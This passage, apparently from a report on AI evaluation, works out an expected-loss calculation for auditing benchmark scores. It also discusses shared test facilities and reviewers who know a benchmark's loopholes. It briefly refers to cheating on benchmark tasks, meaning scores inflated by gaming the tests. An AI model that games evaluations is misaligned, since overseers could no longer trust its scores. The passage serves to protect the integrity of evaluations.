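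The decision rule can put a rough value on an audit. Take the 15-point lead again, with accepting an error 3 times as costly as rejecting a genuine score. Without an audit, the best choice is not to accept the score, for an expected loss of $0.66L_r$. The audit catches 80% of upward errors and wrongly fails 5% of sound results, so with it the expected loss, in units of $L_r$, is

$$3 \times \frac{2 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.95}{6.1} + \frac{4 \times 0.05}{6.1} \approx 0.28$$

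The first term covers bad scores that pass the audit, and the second covers genuine ones that fail. The audit is therefore worth doing if it costs less than about $0.38L_r$. That might justify an afternoon of reading transcripts for a score that only a few researchers will look at. It could easily justify a full repeat for a score that governments and developers will use to decide whether other tests were good enough.

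Shared facilities like NIST's AITE would further reduce the effort of checking a score, because many evaluators who couldn't each build a private benchmark can use the same set of unpublished tasks. A pool of reviewers who already know a benchmark's loopholes would probably save even more effort, because much of the work in a first audit goes into learning what cheating looks like on those tasks.
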